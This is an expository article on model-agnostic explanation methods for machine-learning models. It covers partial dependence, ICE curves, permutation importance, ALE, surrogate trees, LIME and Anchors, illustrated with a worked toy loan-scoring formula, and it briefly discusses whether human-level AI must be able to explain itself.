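# Model-agnostic explanation of machine-learning models, and whether human-level AI must be able to explain

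## What it means to explain a model from the outside

A model-agnostic method explains what a machine-learning model does by changing its inputs and observing how its outputs change. It doesn't use the model's internal workings, so it works on any model. Much of the demand for such explanations comes from areas such as credit scoring, insurance, health care and criminal justice. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) note in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that many institutions in these areas hesitate to adopt accurate models whose output they find hard to explain.

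Explanation also matters in a debate about human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the range of intellectual tasks. Some researchers hold that no machine can reach that level unless it can produce explanations itself. "Explanation" has a different sense in that debate than it does for tools that explain a model from the outside.

### The model as a function

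A model is a function, written f, that takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns a prediction. The inputs, such as an applicant's income or the words in a text, are called features. *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (Świechowski, 2022) describes a neural network as a mapping from n input numbers to m output numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the network's rule by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

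A person can read a model's parameters when there are few of them, but GPT-3, an older language model, has 175 billion. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that an explanation of a decision that depends on billions of factors must either simplify, which makes it less accurate, or report everything exactly, which makes it too large and abstract to help anyone understand the decision. Methods that explain a model from the outside simplify, and they differ in what they leave out.

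An invented lender shows the problem at a size that anyone can check by hand. It gives each applicant a score:

f = 40 + 20·I + 10·A + 20·I·A

Here I is 1 for an applicant with a high income and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 for an applicant with no arrears (overdue payments) and 0 otherwise. The application form also records a third feature, P, which is 1 or 0 depending on the postcode, but P does not appear in the formula, so it has no effect. The lender approves a loan at 70 points or more.

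| High income (I) | No arrears (A) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | refusal |
| 1 | 1 | 90 | approval |

The last term of the formula is an interaction, which adds 20 points only when an applicant has both a high income and a clean record. A high income therefore adds 20 points for someone with arrears (from 40 to 60) and 40 points for someone without (from 50 to 90). Even in a model this small, there is no single answer to how much income contributed, and explanation methods differ in how they treat the shared 20 points.

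Anyone who can see the formula can explain the model without a tool. But suppose the lender rents the model from a company that keeps the formula secret. Three yes-or-no features allow eight different applications, so eight queries would show the model's output for every possible application. Thirty such features would allow more than a billion applications, and a real feature like income takes far more than two values. An outside tool can therefore try only a sample of inputs, and its answer depends partly on which ones it picks.

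### Black boxes, readable models and faithfulness

A black box is a model that people can use only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, or one that they treat that way. Some models are black boxes for commercial reasons, like the rented loan model. Others are black boxes because even an owner who can inspect every parameter still can't understand how the model reaches its outputs. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, call both kinds of system opaque, and a model-agnostic tool handles both in the same way.

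The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as the loan formula or a short decision tree. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, call the understanding such a model gives intrinsic. An explanation is post-hoc, or after the fact, when it comes from applying a second technique to the finished model. Most model-agnostic explanations are post-hoc, but not all post-hoc explanations are model-agnostic. For example, some post-hoc techniques trace a prediction back through the layers of a neural network, so they don't work on a model without layers.

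Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, for example that this applicant scored 60 and would have scored 90 without the arrears. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs, for example that postcode never matters and that only people with both a high income and a clean record get a loan. Local explanations are often easier to produce, because a model that is complicated overall may behave simply near one case. They are also popular, and according to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), practitioners often try SHAP first, a local method that scores each feature's importance to a prediction.

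Whatever its scope, an explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does, not how convincing it sounds. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and that only one matches the process that produced the decision. For the applicant with a high income and arrears, "refused because of the postcode" fits the refusal as well as "refused because of the arrears". Changing the inputs distinguishes the two explanations, because the score stays at 60 with a different postcode but rises to 90 with the arrears cleared.

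Such tests can establish what a model returns for given inputs, but not the steps in between. A lender whose formula was 100·I·A would approve and refuse the same people, so an outsider who saw only the decisions could not tell the two formulas apart. An outsider who saw the scores could, but would still not know whether the computer evaluates a formula or looks up one of four stored numbers.

For many purposes, an explanation is enough if it lets people predict the model's outputs, and researchers can measure how well it does this. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, treat an explanation as a claim that anyone can test by predicting with it. They build a stand-in for the model from the explanation alone, then score the explanation by how closely the stand-in's outputs match the model's on cases not used to produce the explanation.

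Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful to the person who asked for it. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) consider someone who is refused a bank loan and told only that the algorithm returned a "no". They argue that this may be a reason for the refusal but does not explain it, just as "because I said so" does not explain to a child why they can't have another piece of candy. On their account, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way and is at least approximately true. Telling the applicant with 60 points that clearing the arrears would bring approval meets all three conditions, but a printout of the formula might not if the applicant cannot read it.

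### The case for separating the explanation from the model

In 2016, the usual way to deal with black-box models was to use decision trees, short lists of rules or linear models with few terms instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that this was too restrictive. They had recently introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it, and their paper gives the general reasons for explaining models from the outside.

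Proponents of explaining a model from the outside mainly cite accuracy. A model that judges whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, for example, must handle a vocabulary too large for a short set of rules, and words that change each other's meaning, as "not" does in "not bad". Images and sound pose the same problem. If people can understand only a small model but the task needs a large one, requiring a readable model means accepting a less accurate one. Explaining the model from the outside lets the designer use whichever model predicts best.

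Explaining a model from the outside also leaves the form of the explanation open. A developer looking for a fault may want the evidence against a prediction, while someone else may want only the evidence for it, or want to know what would have changed the outcome. People also differ in how much they will read. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. A readable model fixes the form and level of detail in advance. A separate tool can give one reader a short explanation and another a long one for the same model, and if it also measures faithfulness, its user can see how much is lost in the shorter version.

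The explanation also does not have to use the model's own features. Many language models represent words as long lists of learned numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so even a simple model built on them would be unreadable. An outside tool can delete words from the text, measure how the prediction changes and report the result in words.

The remaining arguments are practical. Organisations replace their models often, and a team that relies on a readable model has to learn a new kind of explanation each time or keep the old model after better ones appear. Outside explanations keep their form when the model changes. They also let the team compare its current model fairly with possible replacements, which is otherwise difficult when one is a set of rules and another is a neural network. Allen and colleagues see a use for this in science, where a researcher can train several different models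 on the same data and check whether they all rely on the same features.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a global understanding of a very complex model may stay out of reach, whatever the tool. They also concede that local explanations can be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model may use a feature in different ways depending on the other features. The loan formula already does this: one applicant is told that a high income is worth 20 points and another that it is worth 40, and both explanations are correct. In some domains the law or ethics may require an exact explanation, which could rule out a black box. Explanations of a black box are also harder to act on. A user who spots a bad feature can have it removed, but Ribeiro and colleagues knew of no general way to feed richer corrections back into a model while treating it as a black box.

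Carrillo and colleagues add that the tools can be slow when the model is complex or has many features, and that because the tools work from a sample of inputs, a different sample can yield a different explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues' most important concession is that a readable model with a few carefully chosen features is sometimes as accurate as a black box. Their case is therefore strong for text, images and sound, but much weaker for decisions such as loan approvals, where the features are few and already meaningful. Allen and colleagues report that many researchers prefer readable models in any case.

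### Who or what does the explaining

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with rules that programmers had collected from specialists, and they explained their reasoning by replaying those rules. The best-known example is MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections. Its explanations grew out of a debugging command that displayed the rule in use, as *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts. In the finished version, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a physician could type WHY when MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. The program then printed the rule that needed the answer: given the organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs, an infection from outside the hospital would point strongly to a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW displayed the rules, or the physician's own earlier answers,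 behind any fact already established. These traces were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program printed the rules it had used, but they could still baffle a user. In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) cites a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. The drug discolours young children's teeth, but the rule did not include that reason, so no trace could supply it. "Shallow rules give shallow explanations," Southwick concluded. A neural network does not have even shallow rules to replay. As *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) notes, it has many millions of learned parameters in place of a chain of reasoning.

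MYCIN's trace was a simple self-explanation, which is a system's own account of why it decided or acted as it did. An outside explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate tool produces. Both differ from an explanation of the world, in which a system accounts for why something outside it happens. If a tool resubmits the refused application with the arrears cleared and reports a score of 90, that is an outside explanation. A scoring system that could itself tell the applicant why it had refused would be giving a self-explanation. If it worked out why the applicant had fallen behind on payments, perhaps because of a lost job, it would be explaining the world. Southwick illustrates the difference between explaining the world and explaining reasoning with a dog that comes in soaking wet. Rain explains why the dog is wet, but not how someone came to think of rain.

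The claim that human-level AI must be able to explain has two versions. Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, holds that a machine must generate explanations for its own use to learn about the world in general without a teacher. Świechowski holds that anything with general intelligence should be able to justify its decisions and actions much as people do, and *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) repeats this requirement for AGI.

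Outside tools satisfy neither version. With one attached to the loan model, f still only takes in I, A and P and returns a score. The tool makes the comparisons, and it would work equally well on a rival lender's model. Doran and colleagues make a related point even about models that people can read and models that produce words or pictures along with their predictions. Such models "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves", because a person still has to do the reasoning that connects the input to the outcome. They proposed joining the model to a reasoning program with its own knowledge of the subject. The combined system might have some claim to explain itself, but the scoring model inside it would be no more able to explain anything than before.

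## Measuring the effect of one input at a time

The simplest outside tools vary a single feature across many cases and summarise what happens to the predictions. They give global explanations.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence. The user picks a feature and a value v, gives every case in the data that value, leaves the rest of each case alone, and averages the model's predictions:

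PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, rᵢ)

Here n is the number of cases and rᵢ stands for all the other features of case i. Repeating the calculation for a range of values gives a curve.

Suppose that half the applicants have a high income (I) and half have a clean record (A), independently, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the applicants. Setting I to 0 for everyone gives half of them a score of 40 and half a score of 50, an average of 45. Setting I to 1 gives scores of 60 and 90, an average of 75, so a high income adds 30 points on average. The same calculation gives 20 points for a clean record and none for the postcode.

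But no applicant gains 30 points from a high income, because the interaction makes it worth either 20 or 40. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, therefore proposed plotting a separate curve for each case:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's prediction for one case changes as one input varies. Partial dependence is the average of these curves. For the loan model, half the curves run from 40 to 60 and half from 50 to 90. Their different slopes show that the input interacts with another, because without an interaction the curves would be parallel.

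An average can hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues modelled data from a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Partial dependence on the treatment was flat, as if the choice made no difference. But the individual curves showed that switching treatments changed a patient's predicted symptom score by between -3 and +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

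Thousands of overlapping lines are hard to read, so Goldstein and colleagues suggest starting all the curves at zero, so that only the changes show, and colouring them by a second feature. They spotted the role of marriage this way.

### Permutation importance

Partial dependence shows how predictions change with a feature, but not how much the model's accuracy depends on it. To measure that, *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) used a method now known as permutation importance. It shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much worse the predictions become. Breiman designed it for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

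Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any model. They compare two average errors:

- e_orig, the model's error on the real data
- e_switch, its error when the chosen feature's values come from other cases

An input's importance is either the difference e_switch − e_orig or the ratio e_switch / e_orig. Breiman used one random shuffle, whereas Fisher and colleagues averaged over all possible pairs of cases, so their result does not depend on which shuffle is drawn.

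To apply this to the loan model, suppose the lender later grades how well each applicant repaid, on the same scale as the score. Suppose too that the score misses the grade by a random amount whose square averages 100. With the coins independent, an applicant who receives someone else's value of I keeps the same value half the time. Otherwise the score moves by 20 or 40 points, so the squared error rises on average by:

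½ · (20² + 40²) / 2 = 500

The error rises from 100 to 600, a difference of 500 and a ratio of 6. For a clean record, the difference is 250 and the ratio is 3.5. For the postcode, the ratio is 1, so the model does not rely on it.

### Applicants who never occur

Partial dependence, individual curves and permutation importance all change one feature's value in a case while keeping the other features fixed. This is harmless when features are independent, but it can create unrealistic cases when they are correlated, and Carrillo and colleagues call correlated features extremely common in real data.

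Now suppose that I and A always coincide, so half the applicants have a high income and a clean record, and the other half have neither. Applicants without a high income score 40, and those with one score 90. Partial dependence still gives 45 and 75, because it averages in applicants who don't occur in the data, namely those with a high income and arrears or a low income and a clean record. The permutation importance of income also stays at 500, and all of it comes from these nonexistent applicants.

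As a description of the lender's formula, 45 and 75 are correct. The trouble starts when a training procedure has to learn the rule from such data. It sees only scores of 40 and 90, and many rules fit them perfectly:

| Rule | Score when I = A = 0 | Score when I = A = 1 | Partial dependence on I | Permutation importance of I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 20·I + 10·A + 20·I·A | 40 | 90 | 45 to 75 | 500 |
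| 40 + 50·I | 40 | 90 | 40 to 90 | 1,250 |
| 40 + 50·A | 40 | 90 | 65 to 65 | 0 |

The three rules agree on every real applicant and differ only on combinations that never occur. Predicting outside the region the data cover is called extrapolation, and here the explanation depends entirely on how the model extrapolates.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. To see how much such cases distort the results, they generated data from a known formula with ten features, so they knew the correct ranking. When the features were independent, permutation importance gave that ranking for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests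 and networks ranked those two above three others with the same weight in the formula, and often above one with a larger weight. The linear models kept the correct order because their form matched the formula, which let them extrapolate correctly.

A simpler simulation showed how this happens. The outcome depended on only one of two correlated features, and a random forest learned this well wherever there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, each tree based its predictions on outcomes from one end of the data or the other. Predictions there changed with the irrelevant feature, so shuffling that feature made it look important. Neural networks instead disagreed widely with one another in the empty corners when trained on fresh samples.

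Individual curves at least let a user see the extrapolation. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value, so stretches without dots are extrapolated. In their example, a model predicts tasters' scores for white wines. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted score fell as pH rose and then began to climb, but the data had no such wines at the pH values where it climbed.

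Fisher and colleagues address the related problem that equally accurate models can rely on different features. They calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a chosen class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. For the three rules above, the ratio for income ranges from 1 to 13.5. They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they studied models that predict its scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

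### Accumulated local effects

A marginal plot avoids imaginary applicants by averaging the predictions only for cases that really have a given value. When I and A coincide, it gives 40 and 90, but the 50-point gap combines the effects of income and a clean record. The rule 40 + 50·A would produce the same plot, even though it ignores income.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to separate the two without leaving the data. The method has five steps:

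1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of cases in each. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which uses ALE to plot a medical-style risk model, takes 20.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v.
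5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

As a formula, with interval k running from z₍ₖ₋₁₎ to zₖ and containing nₖ cases:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(z₍ₖ₋₁₎, rᵢ)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the inner sum runs over the cases in interval k. Each case moves only a short distance, so it stays close to real data. The case's other features are the same in both runs, so the effects they have on their own cancel out.

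The yes-or-no loan model doesn't allow short moves, because each input can only jump from 0 to 1. Suppose that I and A can each take any value from 0 to 1, spread evenly, and that they are nearly equal for every applicant. Near income level t, the model adds about 20 + 20·t points per unit of extra income. Accumulating this from 0 to v gives 20·v + 10·v², which reaches 30 points at v = 1, with 12.5 from the lower half of the range and 17.5 from the upper half. Partial dependence gives 15 points for each half, because it pairs low incomes with clean records that low-income applicants do not have. The ALE totals are 30 points for income and 20 for a clean record, which add up to the 50-point difference between real applicants at the bottom and top of the range.

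Apley tested ALE on 200 simulated cases with two strongly correlated features, where the outcome was x₁ + x₂². For a decision tree fitted to these data, ALE came close to the true effects, a straight line for x₁ and a curve for x₂. Partial dependence was badly wrong at low values of both features, because the tree's predictions were wrong for combinations of features that had no data. Neural networks gave a similar result over 50 repetitions.

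ALE is also faster because it runs the model twice per case, whereas partial dependence runs it once per case for every value on the curve. On census records of 30,162 people, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. But the two methods produced nearly identical plots, so correlation between inputs does not always make partial dependence misleading.

An ALE curve adds up the effects of small changes made to different groups of cases, so it does not show what would happen to one applicant whose income rose a lot. It also cannot separate the effects of features that always coincide exactly. When a model has strong interactions, any single-feature curve may mean little. For the model x₁·x₂ with positively correlated features, ALE gives a U-shaped curve for x₁, while partial dependence gives a flat line. Apley considers it unclear which is more meaningful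 and advises plotting the two features together.

### Conditional permutation and retraining

Conditional permutation fixes permutation importance in a similar way, by replacing a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the rest of the case. When I and A coincide, everyone with a clean record has a high income, so the replacement never changes anything and the importance of income falls from 500 to 0. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the two kinds of measure often disagree this much when features are highly correlated.

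The zero means that income adds no information beyond the clean record. The clean record's importance is also zero, so someone who read both results might conclude that the model uses neither. Shuffling the two together gives an importance of 1,250. Hooker and Mentch recommend a related check as the most reliable they know, which is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then train a new model.

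Conditional permutation requires an estimate of how each feature depends on all the others, which is rarely easy to obtain. Retraining avoids this by training a second model without the feature, or with its values shuffled, and comparing the two models' accuracy. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, conditional permutation and retraining produced the same rankings, and both gave less importance to correlated features. In real data on hourly bicycle hire, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining. Retraining takes more computing, and Fisher and colleagues object that comparing two models does not measure how much either relies on the feature.

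Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, developed a more careful form of conditional permutation. They first convert each feature to a bell-curve scale. Then they predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert back to the original scale. Converting back keeps every new value within the observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between features has the form of a Gaussian copula.

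They tested this on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature formula, for which they could calculate the right answers. Raising the correlation between the first two features from 0 to 0.9 should lower the importance of each from 0.167 to 0.033. Ordinary permutation left the importance near its old value for linear models and neural networks, and raised it for random forests. The new method came close to the right values for the linear models and networks but was less steady for the forests. Two importance scores that they built from ALE's small steps did worse, because one was far from the right values and the other treated the correlated features as independent.

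The correction was much larger for a linear regression of Boston house prices that included interactions between pairs of features. Ordinary permutation gave ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, the highest importance, about 220 in squared error. Guessing the average price for every area would give a squared error of only about 84, so the shuffled cases had pushed the model into absurd predictions. With the new method, ZN's importance fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways ranked highest. The restriction made much less difference for a random forest on the same data. The effect of extrapolation therefore depends on the model as well as on the correlations.

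### The model or the data

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. For income in the yes-or-no loan model, they give:

| Method | What it measures | I and A independent | I and A always equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Average score if everyone had this income | 45 and 75 | 45 and 75 |
| Individual curves | Change in one applicant's score | 20 or 40 | 20 or 40 |
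| Marginal plot | Average score of the people who have this income | 45 and 75 | 40 and 90 |
| ALE | Accumulated effect of small changes near real cases | 30 | 30, but no small change is possible |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy when income is scrambled | 500 | 500 |
| Conditional permutation | Loss of accuracy without what income adds to the other features | 500 | 0 |

Partial dependence, individual curves and ordinary permutation describe the model's behavior, including on inputs that may never occur. This suits an auditor who wants to know how the lender would treat an unusual applicant. ALE and conditional permutation also describe the model's behavior, but only near the observed data. A marginal plot describes relationships in the data, whether or not the model uses the feature.

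Allen and colleagues point out that after-the-fact explanations like these reveal how the data arose only if both the model and the explanation capture that process accurately. Goldstein and colleagues offer a partial test for interactions. They generate 19 artificial datasets without the interaction, train the same kind of model on each, and mix the real plot in with the 19 resulting plots. If there is no real interaction, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. The real plot stood out clearly in the depression trial, which suggests that patients did respond differently to the two treatments. The plot for the effect of pH on wine scores was easy to confuse with one of the artificial plots.

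## Fitting a simple model to imitate a complex one

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a decision tree or a short linear formula, trained to predict a complex model's outputs instead of real outcomes. It covers several features at once, whereas partial dependence and permutation importance examine one at a time. Anyone who can read the surrogate can use it to predict what the complex model will do. A global surrogate imitates the complex model on all inputs, while a local one imitates it only near a single case.

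### A decision tree for a whole network

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an early global surrogate called TREPAN. It turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, which classifies a case by a series of tests. Ordinary tree-growing programs learn from a fixed set of examples and run short of them in the lower branches, because each test divides the examples further. TREPAN can make up new cases and query the network for the answers. It works as follows:

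1. Run the training cases through the network and label each one with the network's answer.
2. Choose the branch end where another test could most improve the imitation. TREPAN scores each branch end as reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive there and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.
3. Gather enough cases that would arrive at that point (at least 1,000 in the experiments), making up new ones where necessary, and query the network about them.
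4. Pick the test that best separates the network's answers. Then try to improve it by turning it into an m-of-n test, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. Stop extending a branch when almost all cases there very probably get the same answer, and stop altogether at a set size, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

For the loan model, a tree with a single m-of-n test (here, two of two) is enough. It approves anyone with a high income and no arrears. The tree reproduces every decision the model makes, but it doesn't show the scores behind them.

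Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the percentage on which the tree gives the right answer. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data:

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
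| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On every task, the tree that TREPAN built to imitate the network was more accurate than the tree that C4.5 learned from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The TREPAN trees also had fewer tests. For protein-coding DNA, they had 10 on average, compared with 155 for the C4.5 trees.

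For a model that returns numbers, a common measure of fidelity is R², which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, define as:

R² = 1 − Σ (f − g)² / Σ (f − f̄)²

Here g is the surrogate's output and f̄ is the model's average output. An R² of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting that average. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the best linear surrogate for the loan model is 35 + 30·I + 20·A. It misses every score by 5 points because it has no interaction term, and its R² is 0.93.

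A simple model can mislead even when its average agreement with the original is high. The promoter tree disagrees with its network on one case in seven, and a reader can't tell from the tree which cases those are. Ribeiro and colleagues object that global surrogates tend to be either unreadable or too simple to represent the original model.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate model around a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method in four stages.

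LIME first rewrites the case as a list of components that a person can understand, each either present (1) or absent (0). The components are words for a text and superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, for an image. For numerical tables, the usual version divides each feature's range into four bins, and a component is 1 if the value is in the same bin as the original value. The original case, x, becomes a list of ones.

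LIME then switches off random selections of components, for example by deleting words or greying out patches. Each selection z′ gives an altered input z, and LIME records the model's output f(z).

Next, each sample gets a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

Π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The number σ is the kernel width. A small width means that only very similar samples count, and a large one gives distant samples nearly as much weight as close ones.

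Finally, LIME fits a linear formula g to the weighted samples. Its coefficients are the explanation, which makes it an attribution. The error to minimise is:

L(f, g, Π) = Σ Π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

A formula with hundreds of terms would be unreadable, so LIME adds a penalty Ω(g) for complexity and looks for the g that minimises:

L(f, g, Π) + Ω(g)

In the original experiments, the penalty was infinite for any formula with more than K terms and zero otherwise. Finding the best K terms exactly takes too long, so LIME selects K terms with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

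Take the applicant with a high income and a clean record, who scored 90. Changing neither, one or both of these features gives four samples, with scores of 90, 60, 50 and 40. If all four have equal weight, LIME returns the global surrogate, with 30 points for income and 20 for the clean record. Now halve a sample's weight for each changed feature, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2. The quantity to minimise becomes:

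(90 − b − w₁ − w₂)² + ½(60 − b − w₁)² + ½(50 − b − w₂)² + ¼(40 − b)²

The solution is b = 31.1, w₁ = 33.3 and w₂ = 23.3. Income is now worth 33.3 points and the clean record 23.3, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Other widths give other answers:

| Weight factor for each changed feature | Kernel width σ | Income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 30 | 20 |
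| 1/2 | 1.20 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| 1/10 | 0.66 | 38.2 | 28.2 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 0 | 40 | 30 |

The last row gives what this applicant would lose by changing one feature alone. The first row gives the averages over all applicants. Each row correctly measures something different, and the kernel width determines which of these LIME measures. KernelSHAP, a related method, takes its weights from game theory instead.

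Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. First, the components may be unable to express what the model does. For example, no list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Second, a linear formula may fit the model badly even close to the case, though LIME can report how well the formula fits the samples.

To give a view of the whole model, the method also selects a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the most important features with little repetition. In one test, a classifier separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier's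 accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained with many such words removed, did worse on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). People without machine-learning training usually picked the second version as the better one after seeing explanations for six documents.

### The husky and the wolf

The best-known LIME experiment also involved a classifier that had learned the wrong thing, this time on purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When tested on 60 more, it labelled a photograph "wolf" whenever it had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

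The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but a husky in snow was labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow was labelled a husky. The students then said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Afterwards they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the patches that contributed to each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

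| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result shows that explanations can expose a gross fault to people who know what such faults look like. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow. The fault was also easy for LIME to show, because patches of an image can pick out snow but not a sepia tint.

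### Rules that hold nearby

A linear model's coefficients do not show which other inputs they apply to. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives both "not" and "bad" a positive weight, because the model's positive prediction depends on the two words together. A reader might conclude that "not" is also positive in other sentences, which is wrong for "not good".

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaced the coefficients with if-then rules. An anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. For the film review, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts a positive sentiment.

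An anchor A must hold for the case x and meet a precision threshold τ:

prec(A) = share of altered cases satisfying A for which f(z) = f(x)

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The second line is needed because the program estimates precision from samples. With τ at 0.95 and δ at 0.05, as in the experiments, there is at least a 95% probability that the rule is right at least 95% of the time. When several rules qualify, the program chooses the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all altered cases the rule applies to.

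For the approved loan applicant, the search starts from an empty rule, which has a precision of 25% because a quarter of all applicants get a loan. Adding either "high income" or "no arrears" raises the precision to 50%, while adding the postcode doesn't change it. Together, the two conditions reach 100% precision and cover 25% of all applicants. A refused applicant with a high income and arrears gets a shorter anchor, "has arrears", which is also 100% precise and covers half of all applicants.

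A real model has far too many possible combinations of conditions to test them all, so the program extends its ten most promising rules by one condition at a time. To save queries, it treats comparing candidate rules as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. It samples mainly from the rule that looks best and its closest competitor, and stops when the samples show with enough confidence which is more precise. It also discards any rule with less coverage than the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions can't increase a rule's coverage. The search always ends, since a rule that lists every feature of the case is a valid, though useless, anchor.

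Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what several models would do with new cases. The students could answer "I don't know", and these figures give the percentage of their other answers that were right:

| Explanations seen | Incomes | Rearrests | Questions about image 1 | Questions about image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 83.1% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 98.1% | 57.5% | 76.3% |
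| One anchor | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 98.9% |

Anchors made the students more cautious as well as more accurate. On the income data, students made predictions for 43% of cases after seeing one anchor, compared with 89% after one LIME explanation. After a second explanation, the advantage in accuracy was less consistent. Students using LIME were slightly more accurate on incomes (89.9% against 87.4%) but much less accurate on rearrests (72.9% against 95.8%).

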